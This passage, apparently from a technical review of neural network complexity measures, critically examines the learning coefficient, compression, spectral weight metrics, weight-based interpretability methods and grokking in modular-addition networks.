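Practical compression doesn't use this code. It usually uses quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. For this case, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h divides weight space into cells of volume h^d. If a cell can be no larger than the region of good weights, each weight needs about (λ/d) × log2(1/ε) bits.

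This argument compares only volumes, and a cell with a small enough volume can still extend outside the region. Suppose a network has two weights and an excess loss of w₁², so w₂ doesn't affect the loss. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the volume argument allows a grid spacing of about 0.1. But rounding w₁ to that grid can change it by 0.05, which raises the loss by 0.0025, or 25 times the tolerance. A uniform grid has the same spacing for both weights, so it must be fine enough for w₁ even though w₂ could be rounded to any value. The link between λ and quantization is therefore plausible but not guaranteed.

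Urdshals and colleagues compressed Pythia checkpoints saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each checkpoint, they looked for the strongest compression that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

| Compression method | Relation to the estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Quantization, with the range of values chosen to minimise the loss | Higher λ needed more values, with a linear fit of R² ≥ 0.98 over selected checkpoints |
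| Quantization, with the range set by the largest weight | Higher λ needed more values, but the linear fit was worse |
| Replacing matrices with products of smaller ones | Higher λ mostly needed more parameters, but the relation flattened late in the largest model's training |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Higher λ mostly meant less tolerance for noise |
| Adding noise of the same size to every weight | No simple relation, perhaps because the size of the weights changed during training |
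| Removing attention heads at random and retraining | Results too irregular to compare with λ |

The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because the linear fits leave out some checkpoints and both quantities rise as training continues. The required number of values follows a similar curve when plotted against the training step instead of λ, so anything else that increased steadily during training might have predicted compressibility about as well. A stronger test would compare networks with equal amounts of training and similar losses but different values of λ.

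The tolerance is also a concern because λ describes what happens as ε approaches zero, and a loss increase of 0.5 is large. Urdshals and colleagues chose 0.5 because many of the loss curves bend near that point, and they report similar patterns for other tolerances. The experiments still suggest that the estimates contain information about complexity, even though their absolute values are wrong.

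### Why simple does not always mean short

In a regular model, a lower λ means fewer parameters, so the simplest description is also the shortest. Murfet and Troiani show that the simplest program is not always the shortest. They consider a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads a program's code from a tape and executes it. The code is normally a list of discrete symbols, so there are no nearby programs whose volume could be measured. They create nearby programs by letting the machine misread the code. The parameters set how likely each symbol is to be misread as another, and for an ordinary program these probabilities are all zero.

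Consider one symbol that the machine misreads with probability w each time it reads it. Suppose it reads the symbol r times during a run. How quickly the loss rises with w depends on how many errors the program tolerates:

1. Any particular pattern with b errors has probability w^b × (1 − w)^(r−b).
2. The probability of a wrong answer is the sum of these terms over all the patterns that change the output.
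3. If the program tolerates any s errors, every pattern in this sum has at least s + 1 errors. Each term then contains a factor of w^(s+1), and all lower powers of w vanish.
4. The loss is proportional to the square of this probability, up to constant factors, so it starts at w^(2s+2) or a higher power.
5. As in the examples of w² and w⁴, λ is therefore at most 1/(2s + 2).

The fourth step has a square because Murfet and Troiani add a small amount of noise to the outputs. Without this noise, the loss would be proportional to the probability itself and all these values of λ would double, but their ranking would stay the same.

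Suppose a program reads a symbol once, misreads it with probability w, and gives the wrong answer if it does. For small w, the loss scales with the square of the probability of a wrong answer, so here it behaves like w² and λ = 1/2. A second program does the same calculation three times, reading the symbol afresh each time, and takes a majority vote. It fails only if at least two readings are wrong, which has probability 3w² − 2w³, so its loss behaves like w⁴ and λ = 1/4. If w is 1%, the first program fails 1% of the time and the second about 0.03% of the time. Without misreadings, the two programs always give the same answer.

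The second program also needs instructions for repeating the calculation and counting the votes, which can add to λ. Suppose the first program has 100 symbols that each affect the output independently, with one possible misreading per symbol. Its λ is 100 × 1/2 = 50. If voting protects all 100 symbols from any single error but adds 40 unprotected symbols of instructions, the second program's λ is at most 100 × 1/4 + 40 × 1/2 = 45. The second program is therefore simpler as measured by λ, although it is 40% longer and takes about three times as long to run.

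Murfet and Troiani prove a general version of the bound for a chosen set of d possible misreadings. If a program tolerates any C of these misreadings, λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)) when no other errors can occur. This restriction is needed because a program can't correct an error in its last step. Their result therefore doesn't show that error correction lowers λ when every symbol is open to error.

They work through a small machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. Its code has 30 possible misreadings. They ran it for two steps on all six strings of one or two letters. For 24 of the misreadings, a single error never changed the answer. For example, it doesn't matter what the machine writes on the tape after it finds an A, because it will accept the string anyway. If only these 24 misreadings can occur, λ is at most 24/4 = 6, compared with the general limit of 12.

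The effects of the other six misreadings partly overlap, so the loss curves in only four of the 30 directions. One of the four corresponds to a misreading that makes the machine reject a string after it has found an A. The shape of the loss reflects which parts of the program matter, but λ reduces this shape to a single number.

### Separating programs that always agree

Two extensionally equivalent programs have the same loss, but λ also depends on how slight changes to their code affect their outputs. A slight change can affect one program more than the other because they use their symbols differently. λ can therefore distinguish programs that no test on inputs could tell apart. In principle, it could also distinguish two networks that both check nesting perfectly, one with a running counter and the other with a stack.

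A difference in λ doesn't show which algorithm either network uses. Two networks could run the same algorithm, but one might have a backup component that takes over when the main one fails. The backup would make some changes to the weights harmless and could lower λ. Equal values are also inconclusive, since different algorithms can have the same λ. For example, Murfet and Troiani compare two different machines that look for an A. If the only error either machine can make is one particular misreading, λ is 1/2 for both.

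Because λ is sensitive to implementation, it combines how many symbols matter with how well the program tolerates errors in them, and we can't separate the two from λ alone. Preferring the explanation with the lower λ is therefore not the same as applying the usual version of Occam's razor, which favours the shorter explanation.

Lau and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a random lookup table has a lower λ than a function that returns its input unchanged. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1, and its output is

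w⁸ × (the input) + (1 − w⁸) × (the table's answer)

At w = 0 the model is the lookup table. Near this point, its output changes in proportion to w⁸, so the squared error is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. At w = 1 the model returns its input, and near this point its output changes in proportion to the distance from 1, so λ = 1/2. The table takes far more bits to write down than the rule "return the input", but representing it in this model requires less precision in w.

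Lau and colleagues call the example contrived because its parameter only switches between two functions chosen in advance. The weights of a neural network are more like source code, and the researchers conjecture that λ might depend less on the choice of model for neural networks. The architecture and its parameters serve as the reference language for λ, so comparing networks with different architectures needs more justification than comparing networks with the same architecture.

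### The dependence on inputs

Computing λ requires a distribution of inputs, but it does not require the training set or labels if one replaces the training loss with a measure of how much the network's outputs change when its weights change. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* uses the KL divergence as this measure. The trained weights are then always a minimum, because no other weights can match the trained network's outputs more closely.

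The distribution matters because a part of the network that no input uses can't affect the loss. Suppose a program uses separate instructions for strings that begin with A and strings that begin with B. If the distribution contains only A strings, changing the instructions for B strings has no effect on the loss, so those instructions add nothing to λ. In the parentheses task, a mechanism that affects the answer only on strings like `())(` would add nothing to λ under the training distribution. Adding such strings to the distribution could raise λ for a network that answers them correctly. A network that only counts would get them wrong, so its weights might no longer be a minimum of the loss.

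For a program that is right on every possible input, λ depends on which inputs are possible but not on how common they are, at least if there are finitely many. Making an input a thousand times rarer reduces its contribution to the loss by the same factor, which changes the constant in the volume formula but not the exponent. Estimates of λ do depend on how common inputs are, because an input affects the estimate only if the sampler draws it. Each Pythia estimate used at most about 26,000 sequences of text, so a mechanism that the model needs for only one sequence in a million would probably have contributed nothing.

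## Metrics computed from the weights alone

A mechanism that a model uses too rarely to affect an estimate of the LLC is still in the weights. Together with the architecture, the weights determine what a network does on every input, including inputs nobody would think to test. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, therefore suggests using weights to find behaviour that probes and SAEs could miss because it depends on a rare combination of conditions. Most weights-only metrics, however, only summarise a network in a few numbers.

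### Norms and exponents

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The usual metrics summarize the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the factors by which W stretches its input in different directions. If W triples its input in one direction and leaves it unchanged in another, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1.

The eigenvalues sum to 10, which is the squared Frobenius norm, or the sum of all the squared weights. The largest eigenvalue, here 9, is the square of the spectral norm, which limits how much the layer can amplify a change in its input. Dividing the sum by the largest eigenvalue gives the stable rank, here 1.1, a rough count of the directions that matter. In statistical learning theory, some upper limits on a network's test error grow with the product of its layers' norms, so one might expect better networks to have smaller norms. Researchers usually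 average the logarithm of the norm over the layers.

Norms measure the size of the weights, while the spectral exponent α describes the shape of the distribution of eigenvalues. Suppose that above some minimum, the density of eigenvalues follows a power law:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

The share of these eigenvalues that are at least x times the minimum is then x^(−(α−1)). For a thousand eigenvalues above a minimum of 1, the expected numbers are:

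| α | At least 1 | At least 10 | At least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |

A small α means a heavy tail, in which W stretches a few directions far more than the rest. If W is a large square matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero, there is no such tail, and almost none of the eigenvalues exceed four times their average.

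One way to estimate α from the k eigenvalues above a threshold λ₀ is the Hill formula:

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_i/λ₀)

Suppose a layer's five largest eigenvalues are 5, 3, 2, 1.4 and 1, and the tail starts at 1. The logarithms of the first four add up to 3.74, so α = 1 + 4/3.74 ≈ 2.07. Multiplying every weight by ten would not change this, because the formula uses only ratios. If the tail starts at 2 instead, only two eigenvalues lie above the threshold and the estimate rises to 2.51. WeightWatcher, the software used in many of the studies below, chooses the threshold that gives the best fit to a power law. The α of a network is the average over its layers.

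Interest in α comes from the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, which borrows from statistical physics. In this theory, training builds up correlations among the weights, which make the tail heavier. A lower α should therefore go with a better network, down to a critical value of 2, which *SETOL* (2025) tries to justify theoretically. The upper end of the healthy range is less clear. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) puts it at 4 and describes layers above that as under-trained. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes using α to monitor a language model's training and help select versions, puts it at 6.

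### Ranking networks that other people trained

In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) tested norms and exponents on hundreds of published image and language networks. They used no training or test data and compared each metric with accuracies that others had reported. One metric, weighted α, combines size and shape by multiplying each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averaging the results.

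In four series of image classifiers, networks with lower values of each metric tended to have higher accuracy. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation (Kendall's τ), where 1 means that sorting the networks by the metric puts them in exact order of accuracy.

| Series | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet (5 networks) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
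| ResNet-1K (19 networks) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet (4 networks) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The perfect scores are limited evidence because they come from series of only four or five networks. The deepest network in a series was also the most accurate and the shallowest the least accurate, so ranking the networks by number of layers would probably have worked well too. Martin and colleagues also analysed more than 400 other networks, but their summary covers only 108 of them. It leaves out every architecture for which a metric did not correlate with test error in the expected direction, so it can't show how often the metrics fail.

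Language models were a harder test. OpenAI's original GPT and its successor GPT2-small have the same architecture, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on a larger and better dataset. GPT had a lower average log spectral norm (1.72 versus 2.54) and a lower weighted α (7.01 versus 9.62), so both metrics wrongly ranked it as the better model. Only the plain average of α ranked the two correctly. No layer of GPT2-small had an α above 6, while some layers of GPT reached 12.

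The plain average of α was much less useful for comparing well-trained models. GPT2-medium, GPT2-large and GPT2-xl had averages of 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81, although each model is better than the one before. Weighted α fell with each model, from 9.74 to 7.67 to 7.17. One therefore had to know whether the models were well trained before choosing the right metric.

### A trend that reverses

In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) examined about 150 image classifiers from a contest to predict how well networks generalise. The classifiers fell into groups, and those in each group had the same depth and differed only in training settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay. In every group, networks with a lower α tended to be more accurate. But when they pooled the groups for one of the contest's two tasks, the trend reversed.

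This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when one combines them. Four invented networks are enough to produce it:

| Depth | α | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2.5 | 90% |
| Shallow | 3.0 | 88% |
| Deep | 3.5 | 95% |
| Deep | 4.0 | 93% |

At either depth, the network with the lower α is more accurate. Across all four networks, however, accuracy tends to rise with α, because the deep networks have both higher α and higher accuracy.

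The spectral norm's trend reversed in the other direction. More accurate networks mostly had larger norms within groups, contrary to what learning theory suggests, but smaller norms in the pooled data. Weighted α showed no reversal, which Martin and Mahoney consider the likely reason for its earlier success. Even so, weighted α is the metric that ranked GPT above GPT2-small.

Li and colleagues' parentheses networks also differed in depth. If the networks that count turned out to have a higher α than those that check nesting, the difference could come entirely from depth rather than from the rule.

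### Exponents in recent language models

In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the exponents of individual matrices instead of averaging them. Their signature for a model lists one α for each of seven kinds of matrix in every layer. They used these signatures to identify which of eight base models each of 128 models was built from, and got 98% right. In a collection of 499 models, they also predicted each model's benchmark scores by averaging the scores of the three models with the most similar signatures. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the models scored from 23 to 71, the average error was about 2 points.

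This prediction needs the known scores of similar models, and it could work simply because related models have similar abilities. It doesn't rely on a lower α being better. The signatures barely change when developers train a finished model further. Llama-3.1 and Tulu-3, a further-trained version of it, both have an α of about 2.85. This stability helps trace a model's ancestry, but it makes α a poor tool for finding out what the further training taught the model.

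Averaging a metric over all of a model's weight matrices can hide large differences between them. *AlphaDecay* (2025) reports that in Llama-2-13B, the matrices that determine where attention goes have heavier tails than those in the feed-forward layers.

A low α doesn't guarantee a good model either. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) replaced LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales activations, with a function that bounds them. In a model with 64 million parameters trained on 118 million tokens, this lowered the average α from 4.18 to 2.76. According to the theory, the new model should be better, but the paper concludes that the replacement hinders learning when data are plentiful. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also warns that networks with an α near or below 2 can generalise poorly, and that very well-trained networks can have layers with a large α.

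Some evidence suggests that α reflects changes that the training loss does not show. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) found that, in a network learning modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), α kept falling towards 2 after the network had fitted its training data.

Correlations like these don't establish that the network uses the top of its spectrum. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter et al., 2026) tested this by deleting the strongest 1% of directions from matrices in selected layers of four language models. Across five reasoning benchmarks, the models kept between 42% and 89% of their original scores. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the deletion lowered the score more than five edits of matching strength in random directions did on average. The networks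 therefore use these directions, but many different computations could depend on them. The paper also derives a link between the spectrum and how extreme a model's attention scores can be, but this link depends on how concentrated the whole spectrum is, which a fitted α alone does not determine.

### Looking for signs of memorisation

Preen and Smith tested whether spectra indicate how much a network has memorised. They trained 44 small networks on a dataset of images and 44 on a dataset of numerical tables. They measured how well an attacker could tell which examples had been in the training data, which is easier if the network has memorised them. The rank correlation between α and the attack's overall success was −0.08 for the images and 0.61 for the tables, so α was not a consistent guide to memorisation.

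Stable rank did better, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.60. But the networks differed in width and depth, and Preen and Smith point out that larger matrices naturally have a higher stable rank, so the metric may mostly have measured capacity. Networks with a higher stable rank were also more accurate on new data, so a high value didn't indicate memorisation rather than generalisation.

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found a much clearer difference between networks that had memorised their training data and networks that had not. Their framework needs labelled inputs and the activations these produce, so it does not use the weights alone. For each connection in a layer, they multiply the weight by the activation that passes through it and check whether the product exceeds a threshold. They repeat this over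 many inputs to measure how often each connection exceeds the threshold for each class. The metric is the average KL divergence between the frequencies for different classes.

They compared untrained networks with networks trained on correct labels and on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them.

| Network and dataset | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
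| InceptionV3 on ImageNet | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.365 |
| Small AlexNet on CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.282 |

By this metric, the networks that memorised look almost untrained. Analysing activations without the weights gave inconsistent results. When Khaitan and Banerjee measured distances between the activations for different classes, the InceptionV3 trained on shuffled labels placed the classes almost twice as far apart as the one trained on correct labels. When they compared output probabilities instead, an untrained vision transformer separated the classes better than a trained one.

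But ordinary testing would also have identified the networks that memorised, since a network trained on shuffled labels does no better than chance on new images. A more informative experiment, which Khaitan and Banerjee did not try, would compare two networks with the same test accuracy, one of which has memorised more of its answers than the other.

### Reading the computation of a bilinear layer

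Some methods try to recover what a network computes, not just produce a number that correlates with its quality. The main obstacle is that neurons usually apply a nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. Whether a neuron is on or off depends on the input, so the weights alone give no simple formula for how two parts of the input interact.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear Decomposition*, avoid this obstacle by using a different kind of layer. A bilinear layer multiplies its input by two separate matrices and then multiplies the two results together, entry by entry. Each output is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs:

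output = Σ A_ij x_i x_j = xᵀAx

One can calculate the matrix A from the weights, and it describes the output for every possible input.

If a layer's two inputs are equal in every training example, computing x₁² fits the examples as well as computing x₁x₂. Both functions can be written as xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix. For x₁², A has a 1 in the top left and zeros elsewhere. For x₁x₂, it has ½ in both off-diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. We can therefore tell the two apart by reading A, without finding an input on which they differ.

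A matrix for a real task is too large to read entry by entry, so Pearce and colleagues break it into eigenvectors v_i with eigenvalues λ_i. The output becomes a sum of squares:

xᵀAx = Σ λ_i (v_i · x)²

Researchers studying a one-layer network that recognises handwritten digits displayed the most important eigenvectors for each digit as images, which they found easy to interpret. They also used the weights to construct inputs that fool the network.

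An exact formula can still have more than one explanation. For x₁x₂, the eigenvectors give ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², which is correct but less natural than "multiply the two inputs". The matrix A also depends only on the function the layer computes, so it can't distinguish two bilinear layers that have different weights but agree on every input.

Deeper networks are harder to analyze from their weights because two bilinear layers in a row produce products of up to four inputs, and three layers produce products of up to eight. Pearce and colleagues therefore studied single layers within a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. They found a circuit that detects a positive or negative sentiment together with a word such as "not", and then reverses the sentiment. They computed the interactions from the weights, but the features for sentiment and negation came from sparse dictionaries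 learned from activations, so the analysis as a whole depended on data.

### Training a classifier on weights

One can train a neural network to interpret other networks' weights instead of devising a method by hand. Atkinson trained many small recurrent networks, with about 5,000 parameters each, to recognise one of two string patterns (regular expressions). The pattern `a+` matches any string of one or more a's, and `(aa)+` matches only those with an even number of a's. A transformer with 3 million parameters then learned to predict, from a network's weights, which pattern that network had learned. Its squared error was 0.72 after training on 60,000 example networks, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000.

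So the weights contain the answer, but extracting it with a classifier takes more work than running the network on the single letter `a`. That test would also distinguish the two patterns, because only `a+` accepts `a`. The classifier also needed examples with known answers, which may not exist for a mechanism that nobody can identify in other ways.

Atkinson retrained part of an image classifier 60,000 times, each time to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object, and trained a transformer to predict the kind of object from the new weights. Reordering a network's neurons, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour, so Atkinson added reordered copies to the training data. The transformer's first guess was then right 71% of the time.

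Atkinson then shuffled the neurons in one layer without moving their connections to the next. This should scramble the network's behaviour while leaving general statistics of the weights the same. The transformer's accuracy fell but stayed far above chance, so its predictions depended partly on statistics that have little to do with what the network does. The transformer also did poorly on networks trained to recognise two kinds of object instead of one, where its top two guesses included both objects in only 1.4% of cases.

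### Same spectrum, different computation

Norms and exponents cannot distinguish a network from one altered by Atkinson's shuffling, although the shuffled network may no longer do anything useful. Shuffling the rows of a weight matrix W leaves WᵀW and its eigenvalues unchanged, so both networks have exactly the same norms, stable rank and α.

α can also change without any change in what the network computes or how, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor can leave the output unchanged. If W just copies its inputs, all its eigenvalues are 1. Rescaling each neuron by a different factor makes the eigenvalues equal to the squares of those factors, so the right factors can produce almost any α.

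Ordinary training doesn't shuffle or rescale neurons in this arbitrary way, so these numbers can still correlate with a network's quality. But the correlation is established only for the networks tested. A summary number can help sort new networks of the same kind if depth and other differences don't interfere. Telling two specific mechanisms apart requires a prediction of how their weights would differ, as with the two versions of A.

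For the regular expressions, such a prediction might start from the fact that a network for `(aa)+` has to track whether the number of a's so far is odd or even. It could do this with a hidden value that changes sign after every `a`, which in a simple recurrent network takes a negative weight from that value to itself. A network for `a+` doesn't need the sign change, because it only has to track whether it has seen an `a` and whether it has seen any other letter. Finding the sign change would therefore be good evidence for `(aa)+`. Not finding it would be weaker evidence against `(aa)+`, because Atkinson's training strings had at most ten letters and a network could have learned to recognise the accepted lengths 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 one by one.

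## Checking the measures on networks whose mechanism is known

Atkinson knew which pattern each recurrent network had learned, but not how the network recognised it. A network makes a better test when researchers have already worked out its mechanism, because we know in advance what result a measure should give. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which a network adds two whole numbers below p and subtracts p if the sum is p or more. For p = 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113² = 12,769 possible problems, and researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

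These networks often solve all their training problems early on but fail most of the others. If training continues for long enough, accuracy on the other problems can rise to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The network has memorised its training problems before grokking and computes the sum afterwards. We can already distinguish these two states by measuring accuracy on the other problems, so we can check whether a complexity measure also distinguishes them.

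### Adding numbers as angles

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the later network computes the sum. It turns each number into an angle, like an hour on a clock with 113 hours. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns, so the angles wrap around just as the sums do. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using the standard formula

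cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). Only the right answer gets the maximum score of 1.

With k = 1, the number just above the right answer scores 0.998, only slightly less than the right answer, but with k = 40 that wrong answer scores −0.61. A trained network adds up the scores from several frequencies, which makes the right answer stand out. Different networks use different frequencies.

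### Whether a table of sums would fit

A table of all the sums takes 12,769 × 6.82 ≈ 87,000 bits. Storing it would take about 24,000 parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, or about 111,000 at the 0.785 bits that Song and Ye measured.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on modular addition. Judging by their dimensions, these networks have about 226,000 parameters. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of many sizes, mostly on modular division, whose table is almost the same size as the one for addition.

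| Network | Parameters | Room at 3.6 bits each | Room at 0.785 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Ye, width 20 | 17,500 | 63,000 bits | 14,000 bits |
| Song and Ye, width 38 | 55,000 | 198,000 bits | 43,000 bits |
| DeMoss and colleagues, one layer | 226,000 | 814,000 bits | 177,000 bits |
| Song and Ye, width 1,000 | 32 million | 116 million bits | 25 million bits |

The network that DeMoss and colleagues used could store the whole table of answers at either rate, so counting bits can't rule out a lookup table. They trained it on 20% of the addition problems, and a table of only those answers would fit even more easily because it takes about 17,400 bits.

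Whether the smallest networks could store the whole table depends on how many bits each parameter is assumed to hold. Song and Ye found that the first networks to get nearly every problem right at p = 113 had slightly fewer than 55,000 parameters. They could store only half of the table at 0.785 bits per parameter, but could fit it twice over at 3.6 bits. The lower rate isn't an upper limit, so it doesn't rule out that the networks stored the table.

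### Output strength per unit of weight

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure, efficiency, that does distinguish the two solutions, at least on average. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from weights with a small norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

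Efficiency matters when training uses weight decay, which penalises large weights. Larger logits lower the loss on problems the network already gets right, but producing them takes larger weights, which raises the penalty. Suppose a network contains one circuit that memorises and another that computes, and both get every training problem right. Training can still lower the sum of the loss and the penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit, which produces the same logits with smaller weights, and weakening the other.

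Varma and colleagues argue that a memorising circuit becomes less efficient with every example it stores, while a circuit that computes the sum handles new examples without changing. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which computing the sum becomes more efficient than memorising. Efficiency resembles description length in this respect.

The first test used a simulated network that combined two fixed tables, a general one with the right answers to all problems and another with right answers only to the training problems. Training adjusted how strongly each table contributed. Grokking appeared when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn. When the general table was less efficient, the network never improved on the test problems. When both tables were equally fast to learn, it improved on the test and training problems together.

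"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" measured efficiency in one-layer transformers that either only memorised answers or only computed the sum. The memorising networks were trained on random answers. The others were trained on large datasets and checked to confirm that more than 95% of the output's size came from the trigonometric method. As the paper had predicted, memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce logits of a given size when the dataset was larger, while networks that computed the sum needed the same norm whatever the size of the dataset.

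Efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, however, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some that computed the sum. Efficiency is therefore better for explaining which solution training tends to favour than for identifying which solution a single network has learned. Varma and colleagues suspect that some of the variation arises because the networks use different frequencies.

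The theory also led them to look for two behaviours that they believed nobody had reported:

- **Ungrokking.** A network that has learned to compute the sum should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. This happened. Final test accuracy changed sharply from very high to near zero as the reduced dataset got smaller, and the point where it changed did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues found the same pattern on other tasks.
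- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 problems, slightly more than their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, including one at 83%.

Ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory than semi-grokking because the theory implies that ungrokking happens and that it does not depend on the strength of weight decay. Semi-grokking was one of several outcomes the theory allowed, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have reached full accuracy with more training.

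Varma and colleagues' explanation depends on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without it, although more slowly. They suggest that gradient descent itself may also tend to produce efficient circuits. DeMoss and colleagues later objected to relying on the weight norm at all. A network with small weights can still store a lot of information in their finer digits, and a network can be simple in ways other than having a small norm.

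### Compressed size during training

DeMoss and colleagues instead compress a network's weights and measure the smallest file they can get. That file and a program to decompress it are enough to reproduce the weights, so their combined size is an upper bound on the weights' Kolmogorov complexity.

Running the weights through bzip2, an ordinary compression program, gives almost the same size throughout training. Most of what it has to encode is random detail left over from the initial weights and from training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore remove detail that the network doesn't need:

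1. They keep only the strongest directions of each weight matrix, where this saves space.
2. They round the remaining numbers to a grid.
3. They check that the loss has changed by less than a set tolerance.
4. They compress the result with bzip2.

A search over the number of directions and the grid spacing finds the smallest file that passes the check. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

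Researchers trained networks on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six seeds for each. When networks had suitable regularisation (penalties or noise that discourage complicated weights), their compressed size rose as they memorised the training problems and fell as they began to solve new ones. Networks without regularisation never solved new problems, and their compressed size tended to stay high.

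The main experiments used a generous tolerance. Raising a network's loss from zero to 1 lowers its probability of giving the right answer on a typical problem from 100% to about 37%. The rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

The method of compression matters more. When DeMoss and colleagues skipped the first step and only rounded the weights, the files were about twice as large, and the pattern disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. Someone using only this method might have concluded that memorising these sums is as complex as computing them.

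The networks that compressed best were trained with a regulariser that DeMoss and colleagues designed. It adds noise to the weights during training, which makes them more tolerant of rounding, and penalises matrices that rely on many directions. The compression exploits both effects, so some of the fall in size may come from the regulariser rather than the change of mechanism. One could check this by training with the same regulariser on random answers, which the network can only memorise.

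A network whose compressed size has fallen may still be larger than a lookup table. It is smaller only if the final file takes fewer than the 17,400 bits needed to store a table of the training answers. DeMoss and colleagues report that even their smallest networks were too large to give a useful mathematical guarantee of accuracy on new problems. They attribute this to the networks having far more parameters than such a small dataset requires.

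### Estimates of λ

Theory predicts a value for the local learning coefficient, λ, in these networks, but there is no known correct value for compressed size. A hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, compared the predicted λ with estimates from the sampling method of Lau and colleagues.

The networks were simpler than transformers. Each converted its two input numbers into lists of values, multiplied each list by a separate matrix, added the results, and passed the sum through one hidden layer. To get networks that could only memorise, the researchers replaced the addition task with one that assigned a random answer to each pair of numbers, with the same answer in either order.

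The estimated λ grew in proportion to p in networks that learned modular addition, and roughly with the square of p in networks that memorised the answers. These rates match the two mechanisms, since the trigonometric method needs an angle for each of the p numbers, while a table needs an entry for each pair. Up to p = 25, the estimates for the memorising networks almost equalled the number of answers they had to store, apart from a constant offset.

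These growth rates agreed with theory more closely than the values themselves did. For modular addition, the estimates rose about twice as fast with p as the theory predicts for a network with a single trigonometric circuit. The researchers suggest that the sampler may have been exploring solutions that use at least two circuits, and every network they trained had learned at least four.

The estimates were also stable across seeds and network sizes. At the largest p tested, networks with different seeds learned between four and seven circuits, but their estimates stayed within about 10% of one another. Networks with about three times as many parameters had only slightly higher estimates. A measure that counted every circuit or every parameter would have varied much more.

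During training, the estimates closely followed the loss on the test problems, although the researchers calculated them only from the training problems. This is useful evidence, because in practice the important test problems may be ones that nobody has thought of. But the network isn't yet at a minimum of the loss during training, so to get good results the researchers had to prevent the sampler from moving in the direction in which the loss was changing fastest.

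The comparison of the two mechanisms covers a narrow range. The researchers trusted their results for memorising networks only up to p = 25, because larger tables were hard for the networks to learn fully. Their smallest prime for modular addition was 23, so most of the evidence compares how λ grows in two separate ranges of p, not its values at the same p. They also chose sampler settings that gave sensible results, which is harder when nobody can predict the network's λ.

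### Room for a table or speed of learning

All of these comparisons start with networks that have already adopted one solution. Song and Ye asked when a network memorises first and when it learns the general method directly. One might expect memorisation to come first as soon as the network can store its training answers. At p = 113, with half of the division problems used for training, these answers take 43,300 bits, which would require about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter.

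But networks with more capacity than that still learned the general method without memorising first. Song and Ye explain this by comparing the time a network takes to memorise random answers containing as much information as the training set with the time it takes to learn to solve new division problems. Larger networks do both faster, but size speeds up memorising more.

Memorising is slow even when there is plenty of room. If f is the share of a network's capacity that the random answers take up, the number of passes through the data needed to memorise them was about

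12 × e^(11.1f)

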